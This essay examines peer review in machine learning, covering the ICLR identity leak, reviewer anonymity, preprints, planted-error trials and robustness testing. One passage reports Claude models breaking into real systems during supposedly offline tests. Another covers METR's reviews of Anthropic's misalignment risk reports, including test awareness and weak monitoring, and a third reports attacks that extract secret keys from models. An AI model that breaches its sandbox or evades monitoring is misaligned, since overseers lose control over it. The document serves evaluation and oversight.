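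In November 2025, a bug in OpenReview exposed the names of ICLR authors, reviewers and area chairs while papers were still under review. OpenReview fixed it about an hour after ICLR learned of it on the 27th, but by then someone had copied the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers, which the organizers put at 45% of the conference. The data circulated online, and the next day the organizers found that someone had posted comments naming the reviewers of 600 papers. Outsiders harassed reviewers and offered them bribes, and there were reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers. Some people may have known about the bug since 11 November, around the time the discussion period began.

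The organizers froze the discussion, assigned a new area chair to every paper, and restored all reviews and scores to their state before the discussion. They had considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would be too much work. Restoring the reviews and scores undid both the changes reviewers had made under pressure and the honest ones. The new area chairs could still read what authors and reviewers had written, and ICLR asked them to work out what would have happened if the discussion had continued normally. It also grouped them in threes to consult on difficult cases.

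In its later account, ICLR says that it banned community members who took part in collusion, threats or harassment, and rejected their papers. It also reports that the relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptance was similar to previous years, and takes this as a sign that its approach worked. The similarity is some evidence that the decisions were not chaotic, but it cannot show that they were right or that intimidation had no effect on the reviews. ICLR does not say in either of its accounts how many reviewers received threats or changed a score because of one.

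The reset also makes research on ICLR 2026 harder to interpret. Ibrahim and colleagues repeated their analysis on that year and found a larger gap of 2.8 percentage points, which did pass their stricter test (p = 0.033). They treat this as their best evidence that the gap is real. But they controlled for the restored scores, which left out anything reviewers had learned from the rebuttals. Some of the 2.8 points could therefore reflect better rebuttals from well-known institutions.

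The same bug did much less damage at ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers for language processing conferences. According to its December 2025 statement, nearly all its reviews were already final, so there was little left to influence. In response to the bug, ICML doubled its donation to OpenReview, partly to pay for better security audits, and NeurIPS warned in *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* that using or sharing the leaked names would violate its rules.

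The incident is strong evidence that revealing reviewers' identities while they can still change their scores is dangerous. It is weaker evidence against asking reviewers to sign their reviews, because people who know in advance that they will be named can choose their words accordingly or decline to review.

Even without a leak, reviewers may be easier to identify than they assume. Many have a paper of their own at the same conference, and *ECHO* (Wang and Luo, 2026) presents software for matching an anonymous review to its writer's paper by comparing technical vocabulary and writing style. Wang and Luo tested it on 298 reviews from F1000, a group of journals that publish reviewers' names, after removing the names. With a median of 414 candidate papers, the software's first guess was right 34.6% of the time, or 56.4% with a stronger language model, compared with 0.5% for random guessing.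 It would probably do worse at ICLR, where there would be many more candidates and the reviewer might not have submitted a paper, but an angry author could still act on an uncertain match.

### Hiding reviewers from each other

Conferences differ on whether reviewers of the same paper can see one another's names. The general AI conferences AAAI 2021 and IJCAI 2022 hid them, while ICML 2016 and FAccT 2023 did not. *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other* (Rastogi, Song and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment at UAI 2022, a conference on uncertainty in AI, that randomly divided papers and reviewers into two groups, one with names visible in the discussion and one with names hidden.

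The study measured influence by checking whose initial score was closest to the final decision on papers with both senior reviewers (professors and professional researchers) and junior reviewers (students and postdocs). When names were visible, only senior reviewers had the closest score on 50% of papers, compared with 40% when names were hidden (p = 0.04). For junior reviewers, the figures were 25% and 29%. Reviewers wrote slightly more when they were anonymous, 0.53 posts per paper against 0.46, although this difference narrowly missed significance. Nearly all of the increase came from senior reviewers. Hiding names did not make the discussion less polite.

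This does not show which group made better decisions, since senior reviewers may deserve more influence. But seniority is a doubtful guide to who can best judge a defense. A doctoral student who attacks models every day may see a flaw in the evaluation that a professor of optimization would miss, and that objection should not count for less because a student raised it.

Reviewers who can see each other's names can also leak them. Of 167 people who answered a survey question, 12 said they had experienced dishonest behavior, mostly at other conferences, because reviewers could see each other's names. Some described reviewers passing colleagues' names to authors, who then pressured those colleagues. Hiding the names does not completely prevent reviewers from pulling rank, since respondents also said that well-known researchers sometimes reveal who they are to win an argument.

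*A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (2020) describes an experiment at ICML 2020 on whether reviewers follow whoever speaks first. According to Rastogi and colleagues, it found no sign that they do. Something else therefore probably explains why scores converge after rebuttals at ICLR.

### When a famous lab writes the defense

Suppose a reviewer of the image classifier paper notices that its authors ran only well-known attacks, and also learns that they work at a leading lab. Knowing where they work could make the reviewer more or less likely to ask for an adaptive attack, and none of these experiments tested this effect.

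A reviewer who knows that a paper comes from a leading lab might be less likely to ask for more testing. The lab may employ people who break models for a living, so the reviewer could naturally assume that they tried harder than the paper reports, and asking could even seem naive. The WSDM results offer some indirect support for this, since reviewers have less reason to ask for more work before recommending acceptance if they favor papers from large companies.

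Double-blind review hides a lab's prestige, but it also hides information that would help the reviewer. A false claim from a leading lab could do more harm, because other companies may copy its defense. A reviewer who knows the paper came from such a lab also knows that it can run another attack during a five-day rebuttal, which a student with one computer might not manage. And if the lab's last defense failed, a reviewer who knows who wrote the paper might ask for the right test.

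Scores don't show whether anonymity affects how often reviewers ask for an attack, because reviewers may ask for one whether or not they like the paper. Reviews at WSDM were almost equally long whether or not reviewers saw the authors' names, averaging 2,073 and 2,061 characters, but these averages cover every kind of paper and don't show what reviewers asked for. On thin evidence, I would guess that a famous name makes the request somewhat less likely, since trusting the authors takes less effort than thinking through an attack.

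A better answer would not be hard to get. A conference could repeat the WSDM experiment with papers on defenses and count how many reviewers in each group ask for an adaptive attack. Researchers could also count such requests in ICLR's reviews from before and after 2018, although 2017 may have too few papers on defenses for a clear result.

Reviewers' anonymity may matter at least as much here as authors' anonymity. Relatively few people know how to design an attack for a new defense, so a reviewer who sketches one in detail gives the authors a good clue to who wrote the review. A reviewer who hopes to work in a lab the authors run may feel safer writing only that the evaluation "could be more thorough".

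## Preprints and safety claims published without review

Hiding authors' names does little good if reviewers can look them up, and many authors post their papers as preprints before or during review. A preprint is a paper made public before, or without, peer review, usually on the website arXiv. It carries the authors' names, and anyone can read its claims months before a committee decides on them. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (2026) reports that arXiv holds over 3 million submissions and that computer science adds more each month than any other field.

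### Reviewers who look up the authors

For *To ArXiv or not to ArXiv*, Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) ran an anonymous survey of reviewers at two double-blind conferences in 2021, ICML and EC (a smaller conference on economics and computation). Once the first reviews were in, the researchers asked only whether reviewers had searched for any of their assigned papers on the internet. Finding a paper by accident, for example while looking for related work, did not count.

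At ICML, 269 of 753 respondents (36%) said they had searched online for a paper they were assigned to review, as did 41 of 97 (42%) at EC. Only 16% of ICML's reviewers answered, and those who had searched may have been less willing to respond, so the true share could be higher. Authors had put only 1,934 of the 5,361 ICML submissions on arXiv before the end of the review process, so many of these searches probably turned up nothing.

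Reviewers may also have seen a paper as a preprint before they were asked to review it. ICML required reviewers to say whether they had, and for papers on arXiv, 8.4% of responses were yes. The figure was 10.9% for papers with an author at a top-ten institution and 7.2% for the rest. The correlation between an institution's rank and a paper's visibility was only 0.06, but it was statistically significant across 7,594 responses. EC had a similar correlation that was not statistically significant in a much smaller sample. Authors at higher-ranked institutions were also more likely to post preprints, so double-blind review is least effective at hiding the names most likely to influence reviewers.

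### Whether posting early helps a paper get in

Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tried to estimate how early posting affects acceptance in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Early ArXiving on Paper Acceptance*. They matched each of 1,486 ICLR papers from 2018 to 2022 that were posted before the reviewing deadline with a paper that was not posted early but was similar in 18 other respects, including topic, length and the authors' citations. The early papers were accepted about 10 percentage points more often. But they also drew about twice as many citations over three years as their matches, so they may simply have been better papers.

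To correct for this, Elazar and colleagues used a second outcome that quality should affect but early posting should not, namely whether a paper became highly cited. They counted citations over a fixed period from each paper's first appearance, so that early papers got no head start. The estimate is then

$$\text{effect}=(A_1-A_0)-(C_1-C_0)$$

where $A_1$ and $A_0$ are the acceptance rates of the early papers and their matches, and $C_1$ and $C_0$ are the shares that became highly cited. If ICLR accepted 10 points more of the early papers, and 8 points more of them became highly cited, the effect of posting early would be 2 points.

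They defined "highly cited" in nine ways, as the top half, quarter or tenth of papers after one, two or three years. The effect was below 4 points under seven definitions and not statistically significant under four. Under the two they consider best, the top quarter and top tenth after three years, it was −2.6 and 2.2 points, neither significant.

The method assumes that quality raises the chances of acceptance and of many citations by the same amount, and that early posting does not itself attract citations. The second assumption is doubtful, because some authors post early to claim credit for an idea. If early posting does attract citations, the formula subtracts too much and underestimates the effect. Elazar and colleagues concede that nobody can check this without an experiment. The benefit seems most likely to be small, but the data do not rule out a moderate one.

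They found no sign that early posting favors famous authors. In one comparison, before the correction for quality, the estimated benefit of early posting was 2.4 points for papers from top-ten institutions and about 12 for other papers, but these estimates were too imprecise to tell apart. The study therefore could not have detected the gap of a point or two that Ibrahim and colleagues found near ICLR's cutoff, almost entirely among papers with preprints.

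Robustness papers seem to be posted early about as often as papers in general. In the same data, 106 of the 564 papers (19%) in the cluster on robustness and adversarial examples were early preprints, compared with 17% of all papers.

### What the rules allow

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main conferences on language processing, used to have an anonymity period. From a month before the submission deadline until the end of review, authors could not post their paper or discuss it online. CVPR, a computer vision conference, banned authors only from advertising their submissions on social media. The networking conference INFOCOM banned preprints until acceptance.

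Figures from 2021 suggest that a one-month ban would have had a limited effect at ICML. Of the 1,934 preprints, 1,016 were online before the month began, so ACL's rule would have allowed them. Reviewers said they had already seen the paper in 8.6% of cases for these preprints and 8.1% for the later ones. ACL dropped its anonymity period on 12 January 2024. Elazar and colleagues, whose paper was accepted that day, say they will probably never know whether their results contributed to the decision.

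ICML and NeurIPS did not prohibit preprints when Rastogi and colleagues wrote in 2022, and researchers were still posting preprints of their ICLR papers in 2025. In 2021, neither ICML nor EC had a clear policy on whether reviewers could search for the papers they were reviewing. Rastogi and colleagues suggest having one, and perhaps asking authors to give the submitted version a different title and abstract from the preprint. If the paper proposes a defense, a different title would hide the authors' names from a reviewer who searches for it, but would also hide any report that someone has already broken the defense.

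arXiv itself became stricter on 31 October 2025. After a surge of AI-generated submissions, it began to require that surveys and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere before authors post them. Authors can still post a new defense, or an attack on one, without review. But someone who wants to survey a decade of failed defenses, or argue that the field's tests are too weak, now needs a committee's or journal's approval first.

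*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) objects to the rule on the basis of a mathematical model. Suppose AI is wrong about some question, a share $s$ of papers repeat its mistake, and each of the other papers has a probability $q$ of being right. Reviewers accept every paper that agrees with the AI, but accept one that disagrees with probability $r$. A reader who goes with the majority of accepted papers then gets the right answer if

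$$s<1-\frac{1}{q(1+r)}$$

With $q=0.8$ and no review at all ($r=1$), the majority is right as long as fewer than 37.5% of papers repeat the mistake. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers, the limit falls to 16.7%, and if they accept a quarter, it falls to zero. The model assumes that reviewers are biased against dissent, so it illustrates the effect of that bias but gives no evidence of how common it is. The result is also less worrying for robustness than for many other subjects, because one working attack can refute a claim however many papers repeat it.

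### An early claim and an early attack

Papers posted as preprints reach readers 14 months earlier on average than papers without one, according to *Is preprint the future of science?* (2021), which covers many fields. In a fast-moving field, that can be most of a result's useful life. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) found that language models evaluated in preprints were typically 218 days old when the preprint appeared, compared with 509 days for conference papers. Review accounts for only part of such delays, since the models tested in journal manuscripts were typically already 299 days old when the journals received them.

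If the image classifier paper appears as a preprint in April, a company can build the defense into a product before any reviewer reads the paper, but the doctoral student who will break the defense can also start work in April. Whether the preprint does more harm or good depends largely on how soon someone attacks the defense. A few cases have clear dates.

On 1 February 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner posted *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, their critique of defenses accepted at ICLR 2018. ICLR had announced its decisions three days earlier, so the critique came too late to help the committee. The three researchers could respond so quickly because ICLR posts submissions online anonymously during review.

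*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, February 2020) circumvented thirteen defenses that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted. One was ME-Net, which ICML had published in June 2019. Five others were ICLR 2020 papers, accepted in December 2019, and the attacks on them were public before the conference met in late April.

The attacks also came out as a preprint. NeurIPS published the paper that December, and waiting until then would have left readers trusting the thirteen defenses for another ten months. Tramèr and colleagues had little reason to wait for reviewers to confirm the results, because they had already contacted the researchers behind every defense. All but one group, which did not reply, acknowledged that the attacks worked.

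A ban on preprints would have delayed the attacks without stopping any of these false claims, because committees accepted them all. So early posting probably does more good than harm for defenses that pass review.

Defenses that committees reject may get less scrutiny from other researchers. Tramèr and colleagues considered only accepted papers, because acceptance indicated that independent reviewers had found them interesting and sound. They also had the code for every defense, which was either public or available on request. A preprint without code that no conference accepts is a less attractive target, so it could remain online for years without anyone seriously trying to break it.

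### Safety claims that no conference sees

Most computer science preprints eventually go through review. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* reports that 77% of those posted between 2008 and 2017 did. There seems to be no such figure for safety research. The closest is probably in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), which examined the research cited in comments on proposed AI rules. Of 4,451 citations to research articles, 41.9% were to papers that were still preprints when the comment was submitted. Of the 921 different preprints cited, 43.5% later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. That share will probably rise, since many of the others are recent.

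AI companies make many of their most important safety claims in documents that nobody submits to a conference, so waiting for peer review does not help readers evaluate them. These documents include system cards, which describe a model and the tests its developer ran on it, and risk reports, in which a company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Companies also publish research posts on their own websites.

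One such post, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), describes how its Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests that should have had no internet access. After searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in July. In August, gathering transcripts to share with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, led Anthropic to find some that the search had missed, and these contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. A conference reviewer could not have caught the omission by reading the July post, because only Anthropic had the transcripts that contained the evidence.

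### METR's review of a risk report

Anthropic has published outside reviews of its risk reports since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of Anthropic's models contributing to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions was very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic released the report with one review by its own staff and another by METR. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company shared both redacted and unredacted drafts.

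The next report argued that the risk of catastrophe from Claude automating research and development was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. METR (2026) then published an updated review that accounted for changes METR expected Anthropic to make. This process resembles a journal's revise-and-resubmit more than a conference rebuttal.

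Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, meaning that a model acts on goals its developers did not intend. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic does not know about. For the second claim, Anthropic cites its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its tests of their behavior. Other claims concern safeguards that would limit the harm from a misaligned model. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognize tests more often than it believes, which would make good behavior in tests less reassuring.

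Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of Anthropic's Risk Report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or alignment training.

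METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that a higher risk would have been detected. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so someone who read only the public report would have had too favorable an impression. METR's agreement depends on the models' limits, so it is little evidence about more capable models. Anthropic itself lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities may change suddenly as models grow.

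Part of the difficulty is that some claims are harder to test than others. Anyone with the model can try to refute the classifier paper's figure of 54%. But Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that others can cleanly verify or falsify. Researchers have no agreed way to measure whether a model would try to undermine human control, and good scores on alignment tests may only show that training taught the model to do well on them. METR could say that the evidence was too weak, but it had no test to run that was equivalent to an adaptive attack.

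### How it compares with a conference review

| | NeurIPS 2026 | METR's October 2026 review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Three or four, anonymous | Three, named |
| Time | About four weeks for the first reviews | Published at least 67 days after the report |
| Evidence available | The paper, its appendix and any code supplied | Anthropic's internal report |
| Authors' power over the review | They can reply to it | Anthropic could redact it or veto its publication |
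| Power over the work | The committee can reject the paper | None |

The 67 days run from 14 August, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered the report, to 20 October. The review assessed the risk from models that Anthropic already had in July, so it came too late to affect what it assessed. The dates do not show how many hours METR spent.

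METR saw more than the public could, but in one respect it had less access than a NeurIPS reviewer, who can run the authors' code if they supply it. NeurIPS reviews are clearly more independent, since no author can suppress one. Anthropic did not use its power to redact or veto METR's review. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic made no redactions, and that they made only minor changes in response to its comments, none of which affected their conclusions. Readers know this only because METR disclosed the terms, and they could not have read the review if Anthropic had vetoed it.

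*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit, and adds that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to distrust its published verdicts, since it has twice told Anthropic that the company's evidence was inadequate. METR also works with other AI companies, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed risks from AI agents inside Google, Meta and OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

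METR published its next review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on 5 November under different terms. Anthropic supplied extensive private data and could redact only non-public information. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

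Greater access made METR's review harder for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, Anthropic said, it could help other AI developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and describe in general terms what had been redacted. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and outside readers cannot judge whether METR chose the right one.

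## How often reviewers notice errors

To measure how many errors reviewers notice, a researcher has to know which errors a paper contains. The simplest method is to insert errors into a finished paper, send it to reviewers and count how many of them the reviewers mention. The best-known trials of this kind come from medicine.

### Errors planted in medical papers

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) describe one such trial in *Effect on the Quality of Peer Review of Blinding Reviewers and Asking Them to Sign Their Reports*. They took a paper that a general medical journal had accepted and, with its authors' permission, added eight weaknesses. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 replied. On average, reviewers commented on two of the eight weaknesses. None commented on more than five, according to an early summary of the trial in the Peer Review Congress's *1997 Abstracts*.

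The trial also tested anonymity by hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports. Neither change had a significant effect on the number of weaknesses reviewers found, but those who did not see the names had about half the odds of recommending rejection. One group did not know it was in a study and performed about the same, so the low counts probably do not come from reviewers behaving differently in an experiment.

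*What errors do peer reviewers detect?* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008) reports a larger trial, with 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ*. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors of method. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or about three in ten. Reviewers differed a good deal, with a standard deviation of 1.9 on the first paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, a later article on problems in scientific publishing. Training some of the reviewers after the first paper made little difference. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, looked at ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that it may slightly improve error detection.

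The error reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper had noticed it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. The reviewers who support a paper may therefore be the ones who noticed the fewest errors, although reviewers who disliked the paper may have looked harder for faults.

Reviewers don't seem to notice authors' accidental errors any more often than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomized trials.

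These detection rates may not apply to machine learning, where papers contain different kinds of errors. They also describe single reviewers, while a machine learning conference collects three or four reviews of each paper and then holds a discussion. Apparently no one has published a trial that plants errors in machine learning papers and counts how many of them human reviewers find. Several groups have planted such errors to test AI systems instead. *FLAWS* (2025) used papers from ICML 2025, and Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, put 180 errors into 15 preprints. For *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026), graduate students examined a sample of altered experiments, but only to confirm that the planted flaws were real.

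A trial with human reviewers would be fairly easy to run. A conference could take a sound paper on a defense, remove its adaptive attack with the authors' permission, and count how many reviewers ask for one.

### Mistakes in accepted machine learning papers

Without such a trial, the best available evidence comes from errors that remain in papers after review. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) looked for such errors in 2,500 accepted papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The language model GPT-5 read each paper and listed objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculated figures in tables and claims that contradict the results. In a separate step, GPT-5 rechecked the list, removed false alarms, and marked a mistake as "potentially substantive" if it could change a result or seriously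 confuse a typical reader.

This checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2% of papers. More than half of the mistakes were in mathematics. It found at least one potentially substantive mistake in 36.0% of the papers from TMLR, 30.8% of those from NeurIPS and 23.8% of those from ICLR. The average number of mistakes per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR. NeurIPS changed its rules on appendices during this time, which gave the checker more text to read, but the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages of each paper. TMLR averaged 5.5 in 2025, so a journal's more flexible schedule does not obviously produce papers with fewer mistakes.

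Most of the mistakes are minor. For example, one paper gives the number of optimization steps as 500 in the text and 1,000 in a table. But a few are serious. In an ICLR 2020 paper on optimal control, one invalid step in a proof undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

Bianchi and colleagues tested the checker in two ways. They went through all 316 of its flags in 60 papers and confirmed 263 of them, or 83%. They also planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for all 2,500 papers, the average paper would contain

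$$\frac{4.66\times 0.83}{0.60}\approx 6.4$$

mistakes. This is only a rough guide, because the 60 papers were not typical. Each had at least one mistake that the checker had marked as potentially substantive. Errors that researchers invent for a test may also be easier or harder to find than accidental ones. It was also hard to agree on which mistakes mattered. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker considered 76 substantive and the human checkers 86, but only 62 were on both lists.

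These figures do not show how often reviewers miss mistakes, because the study did not include rejected papers. If rejected papers averaged 12 flagged mistakes each, committees would be filtering out a lot of faulty work, but an average of 4.66 would mean they were not selecting for this kind of correctness at all. The increase since 2021 could come from less careful authors, less careful reviewers or both. Some mistakes may be in appendices that reviewers did not have to read, and authors may have introduced others while revising the paper after acceptance. A reviewer who noticed a wrong cross-reference may also have thought it too trivial to mention.

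For safety claims, a bigger limitation is that Bianchi and colleagues told the checker not to comment on experimental design. The checker might flag an inconsistency if the image classifier paper gave its robust accuracy as 54% in a table and 45% in the text, but it would not flag that the authors had tested their defense only against well-known attacks.

### Audits of security papers

Two audits of security research did examine experimental design. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020) covered papers that use machine learning for tasks such as detecting malicious software. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) covered papers on language models and security, about half of which concern the security and safety of the models themselves. Each audit listed pitfalls, meaning weaknesses in a study's data, training or tests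 that can make its results misleading or impossible to reproduce. Two researchers then independently checked each paper for these pitfalls and discussed any disagreements.

| | Arp and colleagues | Evertz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 30, picked as representative | 72, all the relevant ones they found |
| Source | Four leading security conferences, over ten years | Eight leading security and software engineering conferences, 2023–2024 |
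| Pitfalls on the list | 10 | 9 |
| Minimum found in any paper | 3 | 1 |
| Most common pitfall | Unrepresentative data (90% of papers) | Exact model not identified (86%) |
| Share of pitfalls that the papers discuss | 22% | 15.7% |

The percentages for the most common pitfalls include papers in which the problem was only partly present.

Arp and colleagues show how unrepresentative data can inflate a result. They tested a well-known detector of malicious Android apps on 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores. It caught 96.4% of the malicious apps, but only 84.6% when the malicious apps also came from Google's store. The detector had partly learned to tell the stores apart, and the address play.google.com was one of its five strongest signs that an app was harmless. Overall accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0% because most of the apps were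 harmless, so a reviewer who looked only at accuracy would have seen little sign of a problem.

More than half of the 30 papers had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate. Their authors built systems to defend against attackers but did not properly consider that an attacker might target the machine learning model itself. Arp and colleagues say researchers should usually assume an adaptive attacker.

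In the newer audit, the most common pitfall was failing to identify the exact model tested. It affected 62 of the 72 papers, and none of those papers discussed it. The exact version can greatly affect a robustness result, because a name like "GPT-3.5 Turbo" covers several versions. Evertz and colleagues gave each version a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made 1,000 attempts to extract it with 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time against one version and 16.1% against another.

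Other pitfalls also bear directly on safety claims. In 34 papers, the authors extended their conclusions to models they had not tested, for example from a small open model to a large commercial one. In 47, the model's training data included, or probably included, test data, which can make the model look more capable than it is.

Neither audit looked at the reviews these papers received. Reviewers may have noticed a pitfall and accepted the paper anyway, sometimes with good reason. For example, researchers who use a commercial model often cannot find out what data it was trained on. The share of pitfalls that the papers discuss is therefore better evidence about reviewing than the number of pitfalls. If a reviewer raised a problem that the authors could not fix, they would normally at least mention it as a limitation. The papers mentioned fewer than a quarter of the pitfalls in each audit,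 which suggests that in most cases nobody had raised the issue.

The counts depend partly on the auditors' judgment. Arp and colleagues surveyed 135 authors whose papers they had examined. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All of them accepted that their paper might have at least one of the pitfalls, but on average they agreed with 63% of the auditors' findings.

### Ratings of the reviews themselves

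If reviewers often miss problems, a conference might want to identify and reward the careful ones, which requires someone to judge the reviews. *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews* (Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2023) tested how well people do this at NeurIPS 2022. In the study, 7,740 volunteers, including authors, reviewers and area chairs, rated 9,870 reviews.

In one experiment, researchers made longer versions of ten reviews without adding anything useful. They repeated the summary in other sections, copied in the paper's abstract, and wrote out the answers to the form's multiple-choice questions, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly assigned 458 people who had not seen the original reviews to rate either a short or a long version. The long versions scored about half a point higher on a seven-point scale. Of the individual criteria, coverage (whether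 the review dealt with everything it should) showed the largest effect, with the long versions scoring 0.83 points higher on a five-point scale.

Authors were biased against reviews that recommended rejecting their paper. They rated these reviews 1.4 points lower than reviews that recommended acceptance, after adjustments for length and quality. Two people rating the same review disagreed in 28% to 32% of comparisons, about as often as reviewers disagree about papers.

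People were also not asked whether a review had found the paper's errors. The form covered understanding, coverage, constructiveness and whether the reviewer had supported their comments. Ratings may still partly reflect error detection. Goldberg and colleagues cite a medical study in which editors gave somewhat higher ratings to reviews that reported more of the known flaws in a fictitious manuscript. But a two-sentence review pointing out that the image classifier paper includes no adaptive attack could easily score lower than a page that restates the abstract and praises the experiments.

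### How three reviewers can miss the same error

Three favorable reviews would be fairly reassuring if each reviewer were as likely to notice one error as another. In the first *BMJ* paper, the average reviewer found 2.58 of the nine major errors, or 29%. If each reviewer independently had a 29% chance of noticing each error, all three would miss a given error 0.71³ = 36% of the time. Together they would find between five and six of the nine on average.

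In practice, some errors are much easier to see than others. Suppose that 70% of reviewers would notice each of three obvious errors, but only 8% would notice each of six subtle ones (these figures are invented). The average reviewer still finds 3 × 0.70 + 6 × 0.08 = 2.58 errors, but three reviewers together now find

$$3\,(1-0.30^3)+6\,(1-0.92^3)\approx 2.9+1.3=4.2$$

Reviewers catch nearly all obvious errors and miss most subtle ones. Each subtle error has a 78% chance of getting past all three reviewers, so their agreement is weak evidence of whether the paper contains one. Discussion among reviewers is unlikely to uncover these errors, because it usually starts from what someone has already noticed. A second committee of similar reviewers would probably miss the same errors.

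Omissions can be hard to notice because no sentence or number in the paper has to be wrong. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI systems. Together the systems found 93, and all seven they missed were omissions, made by deleting information from the paper. People may not have the same weakness, but a missing adaptive attack is also an omission, and to notice it a reviewer has to know what a good test of the defense would include.

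Reviewers can also miss a flaw because they share the habit that produced it. Most machine learning reviewers write papers in the same field, and a reviewer who never gives exact model versions in their own work is unlikely to ask for them in someone else's. Ebadian and colleagues found a similar problem in AI systems, which sometimes preferred a flawed experiment because it followed common practice.

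Adding reviewers with the same background only slowly raises the chance that someone notices a subtle error. If each reviewer has an 8% chance of noticing it, the chance that at least one of ten does is 57%. The chance is 58% with three reviewers if two have the same 8% chance and the third notices this kind of error half the time, perhaps because they have broken similar defenses themselves.

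## What it takes to check a robustness claim

A robustness claim is harder to test than an accuracy claim. To measure accuracy, researchers run a classifier on pictures it has not seen and count the correct labels, and anyone who repeats the test on similar pictures will get about the same answer. A robustness claim is true only if no permitted change to a picture will fool the model, including changes nobody has tried.

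Random testing doesn't help much in checking a robustness claim. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker searches for failures deliberately and may need only one.

### Why the true figure can only be lower

Robust error is the share of pictures for which at least one permitted version fools the classifier. Write $S(x)$ for all the permitted versions of a picture $x$, $y$ for its true label and $f$ for the classifier. Then robust error is

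$$R=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}\right]$$

This is the earlier formula for robust accuracy with wrong labels counted instead of right ones, so true robust accuracy is $1-R$.

An attack takes a picture and returns one permitted version of it, $A(x)$. Since $A(x)$ is one of the versions in $S(x)$, it cannot do more damage than the worst of them:

$$\mathbf{1}\{f(A(x))\neq y\}\;\le\;\max_{x'\in S(x)}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')\neq y\}$$

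This holds for every picture, so it also holds on average. The error under any attack is therefore a lower bound on $R$, and the robust accuracy reported in a paper is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

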